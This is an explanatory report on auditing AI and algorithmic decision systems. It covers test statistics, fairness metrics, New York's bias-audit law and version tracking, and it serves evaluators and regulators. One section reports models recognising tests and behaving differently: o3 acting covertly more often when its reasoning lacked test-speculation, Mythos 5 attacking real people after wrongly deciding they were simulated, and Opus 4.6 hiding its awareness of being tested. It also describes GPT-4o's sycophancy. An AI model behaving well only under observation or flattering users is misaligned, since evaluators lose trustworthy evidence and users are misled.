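The 1% bound means that if the true failure rate were 1% or higher, a test with 300 trials would have turned up at least one failure at least 95% of the time. It isn't an estimate of the rate, which may well be zero. It also doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%, because that chance would depend on what the auditor had reason to believe before the test.

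With one failure in *n* trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6% for 300 trials. If the bank dismisses that failure as a glitch and leaves it out, it will report a bound of 1%.

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the bank had made its 200 applications by copying ten real ones and changing only the names. If the program ignores names, the bank has effectively run only ten trials, and the upper bound is about 26% (3/*n* is a little too high for so few trials). Chatbot testers have the same problem when they reword a few questions many times.

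The trials must also resemble real use. In its trials, the bank deleted the income figure from website applications, but branch clerks might type a dash when an applicant gives no income. If the program reads the dash as zero, it will score all of those applications. If a fifth of blank-income applications come through branches, the true failure rate is 20%, and no number of website trials would reveal it. The bound also doesn't cover people who deliberately search for inputs that make a system fail, because they don't choose inputs at random.

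Finally, the scoring rule has to catch every failure. If it catches only half of them, 300 trials with no detected failures leave an upper bound of 2% on the failure rate. Testers can measure how many failures a rule catches by trying it on known examples. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, built an automated monitor to find cases in which models cheated on its tests, and tested it on examples that people had already identified. Because the monitor could still miss some cases, the institute treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds.

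### Good scores that mislead

A test result can also be misleading because of leakage, where test questions or answers were in the training data. For instance, the vendor may have kept its test loans out of training, but if the same borrowers had other loans in the training set, the model could rely partly on what it learned about those borrowers. Language models are trained on huge amounts of web text, and many benchmarks and their answers are public on the web, so a high score may reflect memorised answers more than skill.

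An auditor with only black-box access can look for signs that test questions leaked into the training data by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing the scores. A much lower score on the new questions suggests leakage, although they may simply be harder. To confirm the leakage, the auditor needs records of the training data.

Selective reporting is harder to see from outside. A system with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. But if the vendor runs the whole test 20 times, the chance of at least one failure-free run rises to 63%, and the vendor can report that run and omit the others. Because the reported run may be genuine, the record has to include all 20.

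McCaslin and colleagues describe several ways that reported AI test results can mislead. Some companies have tested several variants of a model to do well on a particular benchmark, or compared their models with rivals' outdated scores. A developer might also publish only the results for a model with its safeguards on, which makes it look safer than it would be if users bypassed them. McCaslin and colleagues also cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. One remedy is to register the test plan and pass mark publicly before the test begins.

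Other tests are run honestly but do not measure what the developer claims. For its o3 model, OpenAI changed a benchmark on laboratory protocols from multiple-choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. Someone who can pick the right step from a list may not be able to write it unaided, so the two versions support different claims. Even the open-ended version only tests answers to questions, so a claim that the model cannot help a novice in a laboratory would need further evidence.

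A test that is too easy has a similar flaw. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find the upper limit of the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve, and METR concluded that these tasks could not establish that limit. METR had to base its judgement partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic.

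### How fully developers document their tests

Published test results rarely include all the basic settings needed to run the test again. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and checked each for these settings, such as the model's "temperature" (how much randomness goes into its answers) and the maximum length of an answer. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. For tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, no result came with the plan and limits of the test.

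When a developer and an independent evaluator had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the independent evaluator gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developer gave none. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, so a reader usually has nothing to compare a score with. Scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of the 181 groups that had scores from more than one organisation, though Reuel and colleagues did not allow for chance variation between runs.

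These figures cover what developers publish, and an auditor may be able to get more. A developer that leaves the temperature out of its report presumably still has it on file. Some gaps may also arise because Reuel and colleagues collected part of the results by scraping leaderboards. But anyone who relies on published scores alone can repeat very few of the tests behind them.

### When a model recognises a test

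A large language model may detect signs that a situation is artificial and behave differently because of them, whereas a credit-scoring model calculates the same score whether an application is real or part of a test. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". It weakens the evidence from even a well-documented test with thousands of trials, because the model may behave differently in use.

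In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

Testers therefore cannot assume that the model took that test for real work. But the figure does not show that the model concluded it was in a test 96% of the time, that it changed its behaviour, or that it can tell tests from real work. Testing that last claim would require knowing how often the same question comes up in real work. If that rate were also 96%, the question would not indicate which situation the model was in.

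A model can also be wrong about whether a situation is simulated, with serious results. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, the earlier Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought the situation was simulated.

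Auditors cannot rely on a model to disclose that it suspects a test either. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified fewer evaluations and disclosed its awareness more often. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

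It matters more to an auditor how much a model's behaviour changes when it thinks it is being tested than how often it thinks so. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where Mythos 5.2 treated a situation as a test and let that affect a real choice, and it flagged 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour audit. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how large the changes were, or whether they made the model look better or worse. Without these estimates, a reader does not know how far to discount the results.

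Researchers have found that at least one model took covert actions less often when its written reasoning mentioned a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI in which researchers edited the reasoning of o3. When they removed passages in which the model speculated about being in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

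Apollo, which tests models for deception, uses this result to argue for deeper access, because an evaluator with ordinary black-box access could not have run the experiment. It asks for the model's full written reasoning, permission to train the model further, versions with fewer safeguards, and the model's intermediate calculations. If a developer can suppress evaluation awareness in its own tests, Apollo wants outside evaluators to have an equivalent method. It also says evaluators must assume that awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result.

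That last step goes further than the evidence, since the size of the effect in one model is weak evidence of its size in others. Apollo also works with the leading AI companies on tests before release, so it would benefit from the access it requests. But its basic argument is sound for tests of deception and similar behaviour, where a model that suspects it is being tested might behave well for that reason alone. If suspicion halves a model's failure rate during tests, 300 clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 2% in use, instead of 1%. If suspicion prevents all failures during tests, clean trials put no upper limit on the failure rate in use, however many are run.

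## Outcome tables and the measurement of bias

An outcome table gives counts or rates of a system's decisions, broken down by group. It covers decisions the system made in real use, so an auditor need not worry that the model behaved well because it recognised a test. The auditor also needs no access to the model. In the loan example, the bank can draw up this table for January to June from its own files:

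| | Applications | Approved | Rejected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 4,000 | 2,400 | 1,600 | 60% |
| Men | 6,000 | 4,200 | 1,800 | 70% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives a given decision, in this case approval. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one. For women it is 60/70, or 0.86, so the bank's claim that it approved women at no less than 80% of the rate for men is correct.

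The 80% benchmark comes from the four-fifths rule in American employment law, part of guidelines that US agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally regard an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact" on a group. This is a rule of thumb, and a ratio of 0.7 doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. Even after a plaintiff has shown that a hiring procedure causes a disparate impact, the employer can defend the procedure by proving that it is related to the job and necessary to the business, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins.

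A ratio above 0.8 does not prove that a system is fair. Suppose a bank approves 98% of men and 90% of women. The impact ratio is 0.92, but the bank rejects women at five times the rate of men. The ratio also doesn't reflect the number of applicants. If an employer selects five of ten women and seven of ten men, the ratio is 0.71, but the gap could easily be due to chance. If it selects 45,000 of 100,000 women and 50,000 of 100,000 men, the ratio is 0.90, yet chance almost certainly doesn't explain the difference. An auditor should therefore report the counts and a test of statistical significance along with the ratio.

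### Error rates and calibration

The impact ratio also doesn't show whether the decisions were right. The same approval counts could result from women having lower incomes than men in those six months, or from the model underrating women who would have repaid.

An auditor can tell these apart by comparing error rates. Suppose the model flags some applicants as high-risk. The false positive rate is the share it flags among applicants who would repay. The false negative rate is the share it fails to flag among applicants who would default.

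Auditors also check calibration, which is whether the predicted probabilities match the actual rates of default. If the model is well calibrated for both women and men, about 30% of the people in each group with a score of 0.30 will default.

A model generally can't have both equal error rates and equal calibration if the groups default at different rates, though both seem reasonable to ask for. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 applicants, 60% of flagged applicants and 10% of the rest would default. The flag is then equally well calibrated for both groups, but its error rates will differ if the groups' overall default rates do.

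| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 300 | 200 |
| Flagged | 400, of whom 240 would default | 200, of whom 120 would default |
| Not flagged | 600, of whom 60 would default | 800, of whom 80 would default |
| False positive rate | 160 of 700 (23%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| False negative rate | 60 of 300 (20%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |

The model is more than twice as likely to flag a reliable borrower in group X as one in group Y. It has to flag more people in group X to match that group's higher default rate, and at 60% accuracy, flagging more people leads to more mistakes.

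The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out the general relationship in 2016. Let *p* be the share of a group that would default (the base rate), and let *v* be the share of flagged applicants who would default. In a group of *N* people, the model correctly flags *Np*(1 − FNR) defaulters and wrongly flags *N*(1 − *p*) × FPR good borrowers, where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. The ratio of wrong flags to correct ones must equal (1 − *v*)/*v*, which rearranges to:

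FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same *v* and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores with many levels, also in 2016. The exceptions are groups with equal base rates and models that predict perfectly.

The bank could equalise the error rates by using a different cut-off for each group. A flag would then indicate a different level of risk for each group, and treating applicants differently by sex or race may be illegal.

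A bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Its auditor can therefore check calibration among the loans it made, but can't calculate the false positive rate for all applicants. One solution is for the bank to approve a small random sample of the applicants its model would reject, and accept the losses.

### The COMPAS dispute

These results came out of an argument about COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe, kept the calculation secret. In 2016 Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation that relied entirely on outcomes. They used public records to obtain the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them were charged with new crimes within two years.

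| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New charge within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| New charge, among those labelled higher-risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the system was biased against black defendants because, among defendants who faced no new charges, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher-risk. Northpointe replied that a higher-risk label corresponded to roughly the same likelihood of new charges in both groups, as the last row of the table shows. Both were right about the figures. Because the base rate of new charges differed between the groups, a system that met Northpointe's criterion was almost bound to fail ProPublica's.

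The choice between the criteria depends partly on whose position one considers, since a judge wants a score to mean the same for every defendant, while a defendant who would not reoffend cares more about the chance of being wrongly labelled high risk. The base rates are also open to dispute, because new charges reflect policing as well as crime. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, a score can look calibrated while overstating their risk.

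ProPublica's investigation succeeded as an audit without source code. It established a large difference in error rates, which Northpointe did not seriously contest. But ProPublica could not determine from the outcomes which inputs produced the difference or whether it was unfair.

### How pooling can hide a disparity

An outcome table can also mislead if it combines data from several places. Suppose two employers use the same hiring tool:

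| | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 100 of 200 (50%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 0.63 |
| Employer B | 720 of 800 (90%) | 180 of 200 (90%) | 1.00 |
| Pooled | 820 of 1,000 (82%) | 340 of 400 (85%) | 0.96 |

Employer A's disparity does not appear in the pooled figures because most of the women applied to employer B, which selects nearly everyone. Their high selection rate there outweighs their low rate at employer A.

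Pooling can also create a disparity that exists at neither employer. Suppose one employer selects 50% of both its 800 female and its 200 male applicants, and another selects 90% of both its 200 female and its 800 male applicants. Each has an impact ratio of 1.0, but the pooled ratio is 0.71 because most women applied to the employer with the lower selection rate. The remedy in both cases is to publish results for each employer, and ideally for each job, as well as the total.

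### What New York City requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* makes the outcome table a legal requirement. The law, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotion unless an independent auditor has carried out a "bias audit" of the tool within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool.

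If the tool selects or classifies candidates, the auditor must calculate a selection rate and an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two. The combinations matter because a tool could treat women and black applicants acceptably on average but still treat black women badly.

If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead uses a "scoring rate", which is the share of a group that scored above the median for the whole sample. The auditor then doesn't need to know each employer's cut-off, but this measure can miss a disparity among the top candidates. For example, if 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 200 candidates, and 150 of those are men, women get interviews at a third of the rate of men.

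The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The auditor also doesn't have to calculate error rates, so a bias audit doesn't cover whether the tool picks people who can do the job.

The auditor must normally use historical data, meaning records from actual use of the tool. Several employers may pool their data, and an employer can rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. Employer A could therefore comply by posting the pooled ratio of 0.96, even if years of its own data gave a ratio of 0.63. If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use "test data" from elsewhere but must explain why and describe where it came from.

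The city lets auditors leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they justify the exclusion and still publish the category's numbers. In an example in the city's rules, the tool selected seven of 17 Native American women, for an impact ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. A ratio that changes this much with one selection is not much use, but excluding the smallest groups keeps them out of the analysis year after year. Auditors could combine several years of data for these groups if the tool had not changed.

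### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Many applicants decline to state their race or sex. Auditors in New York must report how many there were but leave them out of the calculations, and this exclusion can greatly affect the results.

In the city's example, the tool selected 170 of 390 black applicants (44%) and 412 of 797 white applicants (52%), an impact ratio of 0.84. It also assessed 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. If all 250 were black and the tool rejected every one, the selection rate for black applicants would fall to 170 of 640, and the impact ratio to 0.51. If it selected all 250 instead, the ratio would be 1.27. Neither extreme is likely, but the published figures are consistent with both.

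This method of calculating bounds comes from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), which also suggests a simple improvement. The auditor usually knows how many of the unidentified applicants the tool selected, and could publish that number. Suppose it was 120 of the 250. In the worst case for black applicants, all 130 rejected applicants were black and none of the 120 selected were, which gives a ratio of 0.63. In the best case, the ratio would be 1.10. The range is still wide, but about a third narrower than before.

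### What the published audits contain

Between July 2023 and early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues collected all the bias audits they could find, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 auditors. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination in hiring, but the team published its data and code for others to check.

Fifty-three per cent of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex. A full audit can contain more than 20 ratios, some for tiny groups, so a few may fall below 0.8 by chance. A low ratio therefore doesn't by itself show that a tool discriminated. An earlier study found that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8, which is consistent with this result because that study's reports averaged about 30 ratios each.

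Missing data makes even these figures uncertain. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated bounds for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had unknown race or sex. If all of these applicants belonged to the group in question, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure falls to 28% if their make-up matched that of the known applicants.

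About three-quarters of the reports used historical data, but readers often couldn't tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the report. Gerchick and colleagues found some identical results in reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted about tools from the vendor HireVue, apparently because the results came from the same underlying analysis. Pooling data across employers may be an innocent explanation, but a job applicant who reads JetBlue's audit could easily assume that it describes JetBlue's applicants.

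Another 16% of the reports used test data, with some strange results. In one audit, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores, which gives every group roughly equal scoring rates whatever the tool does. In another, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for each group.

The audits also differed in how they calculated impact ratios. An impact ratio should never exceed 1, because the group with the highest rate is the benchmark, but 54% of the audits had at least one that did. Most of these audits came from DCI Consulting Group, whose way of combining data sometimes made a different group the benchmark. Two tools looked for signs of cheating, so being "selected" was bad for the candidate and a high selection rate was a warning sign.

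The reports also lacked basic facts that an auditor would put in any test record. Gerchick and colleagues found no date for the tool's first use in 86% of the audits, although the city requires one, and no job type in 62%. Some employers replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address, so only people who had saved copies still had the earlier results.

Some companies made sweeping claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias, but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

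### Employers who publish nothing

Most employers have not posted an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The study couldn't establish whether the roughly 95% of employers without an audit report had broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two companies could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its use is covered, and outsiders can't see how it decided. An employer without a report may be breaking the law, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may not use such a tool at all. The researchers call this ambiguity "null compliance".

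Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. The maximum fine for a daily violation is $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case based on a published audit could cost much more. Employers with poor results have the strongest reason to withhold them, so the published audits probably make the tools in use look better than they are. Better statistical methods cannot correct for this, because employers chose to withhold the missing results.

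### The Comptroller's review

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged the department's enforcement "ineffective".

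The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results.

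The gap is striking because both sides were reading public documents, and finding these problems required neither source code nor a company's cooperation. The city's reviewers had not followed their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The 17 are only potential violations, and the department declined to investigate all of them fully, so the true number is unknown.

The 32 companies all came from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers with published audits. The review therefore covered employers that had at least tried to comply. Other employers would come to the city's attention mainly through complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

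The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It refused to look for violations that no one had complained about, citing limited resources. Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement, though they write for DCI, which sells bias audits.

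By November 2026 the department had a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff, including a research and analytics division. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department asks about them. The City of New York has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, in *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026).

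### Federal retreat from the four-fifths rule

While New York prepares to enforce its law more strictly, the federal government is withdrawing the standards behind it. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination, voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to rescind the hiring standards in the 1978 guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. The commission had already sent the proposal to the White House for review, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported.

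The commission also voted 2–1 to stop requiring companies to report the race and sex of their workers. Hsu (2026) writes in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* that the commission had used those reports for six decades to look for signs of discrimination.

Neither vote repeals the Civil Rights Act's ban on disparate impact, and workers can still sue. The Justice Department has argued that the ban pushes employers to favour some groups over others. Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, disagrees in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, noting that the ban covers only unjustified disparities. An employer can keep a test that produces unequal results if the test is truly job-related and no alternative would discriminate less.

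Local Law 144 does not use the four-fifths rule as a pass mark, so auditors can keep calculating the same ratios. The end of federal reporting could cause more difficulty, because the city defines its racial and sex categories as those that employers must report to the EEOC. A company might argue that no such categories exist any more. The city could presumably solve this by writing the categories into its own law.

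The possible loss of the underlying records is a bigger worry. In July 2026 the EEOC also planned to propose dropping the rule that employers keep race, sex and ethnicity records for analysing their hiring procedures. Ogletree Deakins advises employers to keep the records anyway, since they may need them in court. If employers stop collecting this information, nobody will be able to draw up an outcome table, even with full access to the software.

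### Sweden's benefit checks

Reporters in Sweden had much better demographic data than most of New York's auditors. The country's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, had used a machine-learning model since at least 2013 to pick out suspicious claims for a benefit paid to parents who stay home with a sick child. Investigators examined the claims with high risk scores. The agency refused to explain how the model worked, saying fraudsters could use the information to avoid detection.

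The non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet obtained data from another source, the Inspectorate for Social Insurance, a separate public body that had examined the system in 2018 and still had the data. The records covered about 6,000 people whom the agency had selected for checks in 2017, roughly 1,000 of them at random, and included their demographic characteristics and the results of the checks.

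The random group made the data especially valuable because it let the reporters estimate how often people in each group made errors in their claims, and how often the model would flag people who had made none. New York's auditors can't do this because they have only selection rates, and the bank can't do it for the applicants it rejected.

The reporters published their findings in November 2024. The model disproportionately flagged women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a university degree. It also wrongly flagged people in these groups more often. The reporters used several measures of fairness, including selection rates, false positive rates and the share of flagged people whose claims contained errors, so their conclusion did not depend on a single disputed criterion, as ProPublica's had.

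The agency replied that the system complied with Swedish law and that people entitled to the benefit would still receive it. A wrongly flagged parent could still face an intrusive investigation and a delayed payment. The inspectorate had concluded in 2018 that the model did not treat people equally, but the agency rejected its analysis and kept using the model. Sweden's data protection authority opened an inquiry in 2025, after the reporters published their findings, and the agency suspended the model.

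## Version histories: which system was audited

The bank's approval figures and its test of blank-income applications both depend on its claim that it used version 3 of the model from January to June. To check that claim, an auditor needs the version history, a dated record of every change to a system's components that includes who approved each change and why.

### What has to stay the same

Two deployments are the same system, for an auditor's purposes, if they respond to the same inputs in the same way. Nobody can try every input, so in practice the auditor compares the parts. If the bank adds a chatbot to its loan service, there are many parts to compare:

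| Part | What it does | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine the model's output for a given input | The vendor retrains the credit model on newer loans |
| System prompt | Gives a chatbot standing instructions before each conversation | The bank tells the chatbot to mention its insurance |
| Retrieved documents | Supply text that the chatbot looks up before it answers | A clerk uploads a new list of fees |
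| Filters | Block certain inputs or outputs | The chatbot stops answering questions about bankruptcy |
| Decision threshold | Turns a score into a decision | The cut-off moves from 0.30 to 0.25 |
| Tools | Let the model use other programs | The chatbot gains a repayment calculator |
| Routing | Sends each request to one of several models | Short questions go to a cheaper model |
| Serving settings | Control randomness, numerical precision and hardware | The host compresses the weights to save money |

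Such changes have caused trouble in well-known products. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates altered the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot on X. It also cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went unnoticed for weeks. A history that listed only new models would have omitted all of these. Even a thorough history would have missed the bugs, because people can only record changes they know they have made.

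### A change of threshold in the loan example

The bank's version history for the year might look like this:

| Date | Part | Change | Approved by | Reason | Checks repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Weights | Version 3 replaces version 2 | Credit risk committee | Better accuracy on recent loans | Vendor's accuracy tests |
| 1 July | Cut-off | 0.30 becomes 0.25 | Credit risk committee | Rising defaults | None |

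The audit found that, at a cut-off of 0.30, the bank approved women at 86% of the rate for men. Although the vendor changed nothing in July, that finding does not apply to the new cut-off.

The auditor can estimate the effect without the vendor's help, because the bank logged every score. Suppose that 1,840 of the 4,000 women and 3,600 of the 6,000 men who applied between January and June scored below 0.25. With the new cut-off, the bank would have approved 46% of the women and 60% of the men. The impact ratio would have been 0.77, and the bank's claim to stay above 0.80 would have been false. The last column of the history shows that nobody at the bank did this calculation before the change.

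### Names and hashes

The vendor chooses the label "Version 3" and could keep it after fixing a bug, regarding the result as the same product. Public names are even less precise. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and had made five major updates to it under the same name by May 2025.

A cryptographic hash identifies a file much more precisely. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string, and even a small change produces a completely different one. The string for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the string for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has publicly produced two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so an auditor can treat files with matching hashes as identical.

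The bank could hash the files it holds, such as its settings, the chatbot's system prompt and each retrieved document, and record the hashes in the version history. Only the vendor can hash the weights. The auditor would have to trust that hash at first, but it commits the vendor to a particular file. If a regulator later obtains the weights, it can check whether they match the hash.

A hash does not measure how much a file has changed. If the vendor saves the same weights in a different format, the hash will change although the scores do not. Nor does it prove that the vendor's server used the file on a given day. (Chains of hashes can also protect logs from tampering, which is a separate use.)

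### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, an update made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at the time at 500 million people a week. The dates in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) show how many arrangements ran under one name within a few days:

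| Date | What "GPT-4o" meant in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Before 24 April | The earlier version |
| 24–25 April | Either version, as the update reached more users |
| 25–27 April | The updated version |
| Late on 27 April | The updated version with a changed system prompt |
| 28–29 April | Either version, during a rollback that took about 24 hours |
| After the rollback | The earlier version |

A user who complained about GPT-4o on 26 April and an auditor who tested it on 30 April would have used different systems. Without the dates, the auditor might have concluded the user was exaggerating.

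The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An auditor who reviewed the changes one at a time could easily have approved them all, so the record also needs to include a test of the combined version.

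OpenAI did run such tests. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy. The company launched the update and later called this the wrong decision. It did not announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle, and it admits that its release notes contained too little information.

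A good version history would have helped an outside auditor here mainly by listing the checks performed, which would have shown before launch that there was no sycophancy test. OpenAI's account omits scores and the number of testers who had doubts, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the warning was.

### The Llama 4 model on the leaderboard

The same month, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone can download. It also entered a Maverick model on LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. That model came second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users who tried the released version soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the answers on the leaderboard.

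The Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena's leaderboard was different from the one Meta released. The entry was named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", and LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions. But as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, readers had no indication that the result did not apply to the model they could download. In a statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and tightened its rules. Wiggers reported in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models* that the released version ranked below older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when LMArena tested it.

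The votes were genuine but were attached to the wrong model. If LMArena had published a hash of the weights it tested, anyone with the downloadable weights could have found the mismatch in minutes. To compute that hash, LMArena would have needed to hold the weights itself. If Meta had run the model on its own servers, LMArena would have had to trust Meta's hash.

### Detecting a silent change from outside

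An auditor who suspects an unrecorded change can look for it in the outputs. This is easy with a credit model, which always gives the same score to the same application. The bank could send the vendor 50 invented applications every morning and compare the scores with the previous day's. If any score differs, something has changed. Fifty identical scores are weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because a change might affect only applicants unlike those 50.

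A chatbot's answers vary even when nothing has changed, so the auditor needs a two-sample test. Suppose the auditor asks the bank's chatbot the same question 100 times in January and 100 times in July, and it recommends a fixed-rate loan 70 times in January and 52 times in July. If the chatbot has not changed, only chance determines which answers came in which month. The auditor can therefore mix all 200 answers, split them at random into two groups of 100, record the difference in the number of fixed-rate recommendations, and repeat this thousands of times. A difference of 18 or more appears in a little over 1% of the shuffles. An auditor who had decided beforehand to accept a 5% risk of a false alarm would conclude that the chatbot had changed.

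Longer answers rarely repeat word for word, so the auditor also needs to measure how much two texts differ. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) counts the positions at which two answers have the same word or piece of a word. If answers match others from their own batch more closely than they match answers from the other batch, the two batches probably came from different systems.

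The comparison batch can come from published weights that the auditor runs privately, or from the same service at an earlier date. For a closed model such as GPT-4o, only the earlier answers are available, so an auditor should save a batch of outputs during the audit. Each output should be dated because the model might change while the auditor is still collecting them. Dima and colleagues simulated this in *You've Changed* (2025) by replacing a growing share of one model's texts with another's.

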